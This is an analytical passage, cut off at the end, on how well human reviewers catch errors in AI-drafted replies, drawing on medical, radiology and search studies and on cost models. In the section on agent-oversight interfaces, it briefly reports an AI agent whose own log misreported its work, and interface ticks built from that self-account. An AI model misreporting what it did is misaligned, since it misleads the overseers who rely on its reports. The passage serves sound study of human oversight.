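In the example, reviewers who spend three minutes on a reply catch 75% of errors. That figure is invented, and published calculations often assume a catch rate too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags for them, and repeats the calculation at 60% and 100%. People who check AI drafts usually work without such flags, and in some of the experiments that measured their catch rate, they found fewer than half of the errors.

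### AI drafts that people check before sending

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the study that comes closest to an employee checking replies to customers. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors each edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error: one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed 66.6% of the errors on average. They therefore caught about a third,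 and roughly 53 of the 80 faulty drafts (four for each doctor) would have gone to patients uncorrected.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, a fifth or more of the doctors must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company that assumes an edited reply was properly checked would overestimate how well its review works. In the same study, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

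The patients were fictitious, so carelessness had no consequences. Neither account states whether the researchers planted the errors or the AI made them. Doctors in live clinics also rely on drafts much less. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three live trials in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the AI's drafts. In one of these, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A doctor who ignores a draft cannot pass on its errors. The invented company's reviewers have three minutes per reply and will normally send the draft, so their work is closer to the simulation than to the live clinics.

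Clinicians who discard most drafts also discard most errors, but mainly because they keep so few drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 real drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69. Clinicians discarded 92% of the drafts and 96% of the errors, but discarding the same number of drafts at random would have removed about 92% of the errors. They mostly avoided drafts with an obvious fault, such as an incomplete answer or another patient's data. A few subtle faults, including failure to escalate a case that needed more care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it is weak evidence.

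Reviewers did better in two studies of medical notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. Auditors checked 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Every physician except the least experienced removed it. With only six decisions about a single error, the true catch rate could be between about 36% and nearly 100%. The auditors also found six omissions, which they considered minor because physicians writing without AI had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

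*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in the notes by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who reads back a dictated note usually remembers what it should say, but an employee who reads a reply about a refund may never have seen the customer's order.

### Wrong advice from an AI

In most of the other experiments, the AI advises and the person decides. They test for automation bias, in which users follow an automated system's incorrect advice or overlook problems it fails to flag (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes over-reliance to the way people divide limited attention among tasks. A busy person is especially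 likely to skip an independent check of the machine's advice. The closest measure to a catch rate in these experiments is how often the person reaches the right answer when the advice is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues found some of the lowest catch rates. In their study, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

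Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI literacy would resist wrong advice from a chatbot. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of this training, including how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

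Physicians in the second group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of their cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. This gap understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. All the participants had taken the training, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians, but it can't show how much the training helped.

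Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial demonstrates the effect of wrong information in general. The trial's design cannot rule this out, because no participant received the same wrong advice from a colleague. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports an earlier experiment that made this comparison. Radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong and was labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians under both labels, and it misled the non-radiologists more.

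This supports the reply that reviewers would also believe a colleague's wrong answer, but it doesn't raise the catch rate or help the customers who receive wrong answers. The reply matters more for choosing a remedy, because a warning about AI in particular may do little to help a reviewer who would believe any plausible text.

Some studies report much smaller numbers that are easy to misread. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage exceeded a 25% threshold. The other 93% were not all errors that the experts caught, because they include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. A catch rate would have to be calculated from only the assessments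 in which the advice was wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A company therefore can't assume that sceptical reviewers only help, because they will also reject some correct replies.

### Reviewers who expect few errors

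*Counting the Bandages* also tests how the AI reviewer's expectations alone affect the number of errors it catches. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked 40 briefs, each with nine figures drawn from company accounts. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and caught only 3 of the 12 wrong figures (25%), and the other 9 reached the client.

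The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every missed error was one where it hadn't looked up such a line. A warning made little difference. In another run, the instructions again gave the 3% figure but added that claims about the drafter's record were unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified but checked nothing, and 7 of the 12 errors got through.

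Given what its instructions stated, the reviewer's choice was reasonable, because 3% is below the experiment's break-even rate of 4.5%. The mathematical model in the paper extends this to any reviewer who weighs time against harm. Suppose a share p of drafts is wrong, an escaped error costs L minutes of someone's time later, and correcting one now takes R minutes. The reviewer finds errors along the catch curve, with dmax at 1. After r minutes, the probability that the draft contains an error the reviewer has not found is p × exp(−k × r). One more minute finds it with a chance of about k, which saves L − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when that minute saves no more than it costs:

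p × exp(−k × r) × k × (L − R) = 1

The first part of this expression, p × exp(−k × r), is also the share of drafts that go out with an error. At the stopping point it equals 1 / (k × (L − R)), which does not depend on p. If the AI improves, the ideal reviewer spends less time checking, and just as many errors escape as before. The catch rate is

d = 1 − 1 / (k × (L − R) × p)

In the paper's illustrative example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find (so k is 0.2) and 10 minutes to repair, and causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes if it escapes. The reviewer catches 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, 72% when 3% are wrong and 15% when 1% are wrong. Below 0.85%, checking is not worthwhile. A catch rate measured on an older, worse model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the reviewers are perfectly rational.

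Reviewers do worse when they misjudge the AI's error rate, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. When more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its real value saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors make the total loss 34 minutes higher. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its real value wastes only 7 minutes.

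People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect among experts at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the usual workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12% on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers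 missed during normal work, so those cancers were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Reviewers of an AI that rarely makes errors might therefore approve more of the replies they doubt, but also spoil fewer correct ones.

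The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Caruso and colleagues' data, small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, because this reminded them how rarely there was anything to find. Few reviewers of customer replies get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the shift reversed, and they counted more items as belonging to the rare category. All 29 publications concern visual search, so they don't show whether checking text is more like searching or sorting.

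A particular kind of error can be rare even where errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the invented company, serious errors occur in 0.3% of replies. If its reviewers catch a smaller share of these than of minor errors, a single average catch rate will understate the residual harm.

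Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people who seldom see a target start to respond more quickly, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they would take back if they could. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention after an experiment with 60 people. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations from experience affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions. A reviewer who has approved a thousand good replies may therefore behave differently from one who has read that the AI is 97% accurate.

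### Time pressure and long sessions

In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught about a third of the errors when allowed one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. These rates come from only 25 faulty drafts per lookup limit.

Evidence about people under time pressure is more limited. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, whether or not they had to hurry. But when they hurried, their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. A company that counts errors without measuring the loss per error would miss this damage.

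Extra time reduces some misses more than others. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggest that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little except more time and attention reduces these misses. People miss faint targets more consistently. In the catch curve, a plain typo that the reviewer skipped is more likely to be caught as review time increases, while an error that the reviewer would overlook on every reading lowers the ceiling, dmax.

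Long sessions may harm reviewers' performance less than psychologists have long believed. In a classic experiment by Mackworth, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline among 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2% because they raised fewer false alarms.

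Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work, and the results were mixed. A brief wartime report on radar operators described a decline in performance after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later radar study with 16 operators found none. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth case and raised 19% fewer false alarms.

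The English experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and a second expert also read every mammogram. The result gives a company no reason to assume that reviewers in similar conditions catch a smaller share of errors with each hour they work. It provides little evidence about reviewers who must clear a fixed number of replies an hour. Time of day may also have a separate effect, since the 197 radiologists mentioned earlier wrongly flagged more healthy cases later in the morning.

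### Wording, expertise and evidence on the screen

AI-written text is fluent whether or not it is correct, as *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out in its discussion of clinical records. This fluency may make reviewers less careful, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias, so the size of any effect on the catch rate is still unknown.

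There is better evidence that expertise in the task helps. Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A company could therefore catch considerably more errors by giving refund questions to reviewers who know the refund rules, but it shouldn't expect them to catch everything. Experience of checking AI output is different, because if the output is usually right, each correct reply gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next. The patient-message researchers suggested that the many correct drafts may have made the doctors in their study less vigilant.

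A reviewer also needs something to compare the output with. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company's accounts, and 44% to 67% of other kinds of wrong figures. A reviewer can spot a figure copied from another company from the brief alone, because the same number appears there twice. The reviewer has to look up the source to notice transposed digits.

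Omissions are hard to catch for the same reason. *For the record* notes that a reviewer has to recognise what is missing when nothing on the page is wrong. In the patient-message simulation, only 5 of the 20 doctors dealt with the reply that failed to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis. But at least 13 of the same doctors also missed a visible error, the typo in the name of the medicine.

At the invented company, a reply might promise a refund within 60 days when the limit is 30. A reviewer who sees only the reply must remember the rule to catch the error, while one who has the current rule open can compare the two numbers. If the reply correctly states the 30-day limit but omits that sale items are excluded, the reviewer must also think to check whether the customer bought a sale item. A company that estimates its catch rate only from replies with wrong numbers will overestimate how often reviewers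 catch missing conditions.

### Catch rates for planning

The table gives the measured catch rates and the share of cases that contained an error, because reviewers tend to catch a higher proportion of errors when they see errors more often.

| Reviewers and task | Errors caught | Cases with an error | How far it transfers to checking AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors editing AI replies to patients | About 33% (25–35% for each error) | 22% | Closest task, but only 20 doctors and fictitious patients |
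| Radiologists given wrong AI ratings | 20% if inexperienced, 46% if very experienced | 30%, after 10 correct cases | Shows the pull of a trusted system, on images |
| Trained physicians given wrong chatbot advice | About 54–62%, inferred from averages | 50% | Written cases, but physicians made their own diagnosis and could ignore the advice |
| Radiologists reading planted cancers at work | 70% | About 1% | Real work with rare errors, but a highly practised visual task |
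| Radiologists reading the same cancers in a laboratory | 88% | 50% | Shows how a test full of errors can flatter reviewers |
| Physicians editing AI discharge notes | 5 of 6 | One invented treatment | Too small to plan with |
| People reviewing speech-recognition notes | About 88% | 64% | An upper value, for reviewers who know what the text should say |
| AI reviewer told to expect 3% errors | 25%, against 100% when told the truth | 30% | Shows the effect of expectations, but not in people |

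A company whose reviewers read AI drafts without the facts in front of them has little basis for assuming they catch more than about a third of the errors. If reviewers can see the customer's record and the current rules on the screen, 50% to 70% is a reasonable range to try, though no study in the table tested exactly that setup. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, which is a reason to start near the lower end of the range.

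For the invented company, the assumed catch rate determines whether review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch a third of the errors in the 2,400 riskiest replies instead of three quarters, they stop 60 errors a week instead of 135. Residual harm rises from about 7,500 to 13,200 euros, and the net value of review after reviewer pay falls from 6,600 to 900 euros. At a catch rate of 60%, the net value would be about 4,500 euros, and below 27% the policy would lose money.

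The rarity of errors could push the catch rate towards that limit. In the mammogram study, rarity lowered the catch rate from 88% to 70%. The same proportional drop would lower a catch rate of one third to about 27%. The drop is probably smaller here, because 7.5% of the replies in the routed queue are wrong, while only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Sending reviewers a queue with a higher share of errors may therefore raise their catch rate as well as the number of errors they see.

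## Changing the review step so that people catch more

A company can raise its catch rate without giving reviewers more time. It can help them find errors faster, which raises k in the catch curve, or help them see errors they would overlook however long they read, which raises the curve's ceiling, dmax. Most such changes take up some of the reviewer's time, so a change helps only if it catches more errors than ordinary checking would in the same time.

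### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes a person stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis serve this purpose. With AI, it usually means making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A reviewer who has already worked out that a customer is not entitled to a refund should notice when the draft grants one.

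Earlier results were mixed. In one-off decisions, forcing methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that summarises this research. But three forcing methods failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested the method on a simulated AI that was breaking down. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that, they were told, had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had set the AI's recommendations by hand so that nine were right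 in the first block of ten, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had failed.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

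Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. The catch rate was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who gave their own answer first. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is about −2 to 27 points, so the result doesn't establish that answering first lowers the catch rate, but it also gives no sign that answering first helps.

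Participants who answered first stayed about as accurate at classifying the sounds by themselves, but from the second block on, they were less accurate with the AI than without it. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

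Deferring was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.2 to 0.04 × 0.8, or 6 to 1. Answering first reveals the disagreement, but it doesn't help the person decide which answer is wrong.

The participants also rejected at least 9% of the AI's correct recommendations in the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time. The experiment is a limited model of real work because the blocks always came in the same order, the mismatched pictures coincided with the AI's complete failure, and participants were told only the patient's age group, sex and where on the chest the recording was made.

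A larger experiment also found that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion made no difference to final accuracy. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with the AI's suggestion shown either before or after their own answer. Seeing the AI first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was, by as much as 19 percentage points among physicians who also got a written explanation. This was a mild test of answering first, because people who saw the AI's suggestion first later reconsidered every image with the suggestion hidden. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that forcing users to give a hypothesis first might still work better than adding more detailed explanations.

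The method takes time, and reviewers may dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective forcing methods frustrating or cumbersome. At the invented company, reviewers might have to record whether a refund is due, and how much, before the draft appears. If this takes one of their three minutes and contributes nothing to the checking, the catch rate drops from 75% to 63%. Even if the step also raised the ceiling on the catch rate to 100%, the rate would recover only to 70%. The step can therefore improve the catch rate only if it replaces work the reviewer would have done anyway, such as opening the customer's record and finding the rule.

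### Prompts that point to doubtful outputs

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead gave reviewers information about the AI. In their randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation.

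According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it was 100%.

Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning, including the alternatives they considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same research team, which had a similar design, wrong recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points. The nudge might therefore recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different participants and different versions of ChatGPT.

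The results most likely differ because the nudge helped physicians decide which recommendations to doubt, while the participants who classified heart sounds had only a reassuring accuracy figure that was no longer true. Physicians could also compare the recommendation with the symptoms and test results in the written cases, whereas someone unsure of a heart sound could only listen again. The studies also measured different outcomes. A physician can gain points on a reasoning score by listing more evidence against a wrong diagnosis without rejecting it, but a heart sound is either classified correctly or not.

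The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. It also used planted errors, which the rating models may spot more easily than natural ones. If all three models make the same mistake, the light turns green on a wrong answer, and the reviewer may check it less carefully.

A company that copied the traffic light would have to change the thresholds. The 2,400 replies in its review queue were chosen for their high risk scores, so a light that turns red for above-average risk would be red on nearly all of them. Using the light only to decide how long to spend on each reply would add little. If it marked half of the queue, that half contained three quarters of the errors, and reviewers spent four minutes on each marked reply and two on each of the others, they would stop 139 errors instead of 135. For reviewers to do much better, the prompt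 has to show them what to check within the reply, for example by highlighting a refund deadline that doesn't match the current rules.

A general warning is a poor substitute for telling the reviewer the true error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer looked up seven fewer lines per brief with the warning than when it knew the rate.

### Sources and calculations beside the draft

Reviewers are more likely to check a claim if checking it is easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a reply about a refund, the company could show the relevant rule, the purchase date and the number of days between the purchase and the refund request next to the sentence they support.

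*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version for an AI agent that looks up answers on the web. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the agent's log and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and a plainer one for the other four.

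When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the plain one. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that they rejected with the plain interface. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

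One possible cause is that the labels were based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly judged that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors in other parts of the process. In an earlier study with the same agent, a participant accepted the log's count of three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed only two. A company should therefore have ordinary software fetch the order record and the text of the rule, because an AI's summary of its sources can repeat the error the reviewer is looking for.

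Faster checking raises the catch rate only if reviewers use the time they save to keep checking the same reply. If the company's reviewers sped up as much as the participants did and still spent three minutes on each reply, their catch rate would be 79% instead of 75%, according to the catch curve. If they moved on sooner, they could read more replies, but their catch rate would not rise.

### Explanations

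An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people decided whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI classified ten correctly. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding a written explanation from a language model increased the gain to 13.4 points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with the explanation.

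Overall, the explanation still raised accuracy more than the bare prediction did, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, a bare prediction would give better overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. A company that judges its review screen by overall accuracy could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch. An explanation increases residual harm when the draft is wrong. When the draft is correct, it mainly helps by preventing a false rejection, since most correct drafts would reach the customer without it.

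Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians in the experiment, with or without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written by the lead author's department after Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, describes expertise as a "firewall". The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because without the AI the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, which left few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Expertise probably does help, since medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, but wrong suggestions often misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who were also experts.

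Explanations can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. A company should therefore test explanations on its own reviewers and measure their accuracy separately on correct and wrong drafts.

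### Checklists and shorter sessions

A checklist can help reviewers catch omissions by prompting them to look for something that isn't on the page. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They flagged 51% of the planted errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something that was. They also objected to 10% of its correct outputs. At the invented company, the question "Did the customer buy a sale item?" would prompt reviewers to look for the missing condition in a reply about refunds.

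There is little direct evidence that checklists help people catch AI errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a list of requirements, which is similar to a checklist. People found more errors with an early version of the list than with a flowchart or a summary with citations, but the final version did not increase the number of errors caught.

People can also complete a compulsory step without checking anything. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with a literature-review tool that requires human approval at several points. Even so, 35% reported high trust in its AI-generated summaries without additional human checking. The survey didn't measure how carefully they checked. A checklist that asks the reviewer to type in the purchase date is harder to complete without checking than one with a box to tick, but it takes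 longer. Four questions at 15 seconds each would take a third of the reviewer's time for each reply.

Shorter sessions are meant to keep reviewers alert, but the mammogram readers in England did not detect a smaller share of cancers during long sessions, so the benefit is uncertain. If the company shortens sessions but expects the same number of replies, it adds to the time pressure, which AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, links to overreliance on automation.

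Suppose the company instead gives reviewers a paid ten-minute break in every two hours of checking. They can then read about 200 fewer of the 2,400 replies each week. If those 200 had errors at the average rate, reviewers would have to catch 82% of the errors in the rest, up from 75%, to stop as many as before. A smaller increase would be enough if the company skipped the replies with the lowest risk scores.

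### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. A doctor interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described a system in which an assistant physician and a senior physician both review the findings. The second reviewer adds less if both tend to miss the same errors.

If each reviewer catches 75% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 × 0.25 of them, or about 6%, and together they catch 94%. Now suppose that one error in five is invisible to both, perhaps because the handbook they use is out of date. To catch 75% of all errors, each must catch 94% of the visible ones (0.75/0.8). Together they catch nearly all the visible errors, but those are only 80% of the total. In general, if a share b of errors is invisible to both and each reviewer catches a share d of all errors, the two together catch

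(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − d/(1 − b))²)

If b is 25%, each reviewer already catches every visible error and the second one adds nothing.

The 2,400 replies in the routed queue contain errors that would cause about 13,600 euros of harm a week. A second three-minute review of every reply would cost another 3,600 euros in pay.

| Share of errors invisible to both | Caught by one reviewer | Caught by two | Extra harm prevented per week (euros) |
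|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 94% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 75% | 88% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 600 |

Even with independent reviewers, checking the whole queue twice costs more than it saves. A second review makes sense for replies that are likely enough to contain a serious error. If an error would cost 500 euros and the reviewers are independent, a second review costing 1.50 euros is worthwhile when the probability of an error before any review exceeds 1.6%. If one error in five is invisible to both reviewers, the threshold rises to 6.4%.

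The middle row of the table matches the company's catch curve, which has a ceiling of 90%. On that curve, one reviewer who spends six minutes on a reply also catches 88% of errors. A second reviewer with the same training and the same screen therefore adds no more than extra time for the first. A second reviewer helps more if they know different things, such as a billing specialist following a customer-service agent, and if they can't see the first reviewer's verdict. Seeing a colleague's approval might sway them, since physicians in an experiment described earlier followed wrong advice that they believed came from a radiologist.

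### An AI that points out possible errors

A second AI model can read each draft and flag possible mistakes for the reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because some systems caught errors that others missed. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, which people also tend to miss. The test did not measure false alarms, so it doesn't show how much of a reviewer's time the flags would waste.

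The effect on the catch rate depends on what reviewers do with the rest of the draft. If the AI flags a share a of the errors, the reviewer corrects a share h of the flagged ones and catches a share u of the unflagged ones, then

catch rate = a × h + (1 − a) × u

Suppose the assistant flags 70% of errors (a = 0.7) and reviewers catch 80% of the flagged ones (h = 0.8). If reviewers still catch 75% of the unflagged errors, as they did without the assistant, the overall catch rate rises from 75% to about 79%. But if they come to rely on the flags and catch only 40% of the unflagged errors, it falls to 68%. The assistant raises the catch rate only if u, the share of unflagged errors that reviewers catch, stays above about 63%. The assistant is a much safer choice where reviewers catch only a third of errors by themselves, because the overall rate would be 56% even if they caught no unflagged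 errors.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates food-assistance payments. When the AI's detection rate falls to 60%, adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the number of jurisdictions that reach the target from 17 to 25. The simulation also assumes that one flag in five is false, so when the AI flags more errors, people also have more correct cases to check.

Reviewers may stop using an assistant that they have to open themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post about a prospective trial, describes emergency doctors who used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on. The company could show the flags automatically, but only after the reviewer has read the draft once without them. This would give reviewers a reason to keep looking for unflagged errors, though they would have to look at every flagged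 reply a second time.

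## Review time, queues and backlogs

The invented company's plan to spend three minutes on each of its 2,400 riskiest replies takes 7,200 minutes a week, which is all the time its four reviewers have. The weekly totals match, but replies arrive in bunches, and reviewers can't save idle minutes from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

Work for review can arrive in large bursts. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An office with only enough examiners for an average month would have fallen far behind.

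### How waits grow as reviewers get busier

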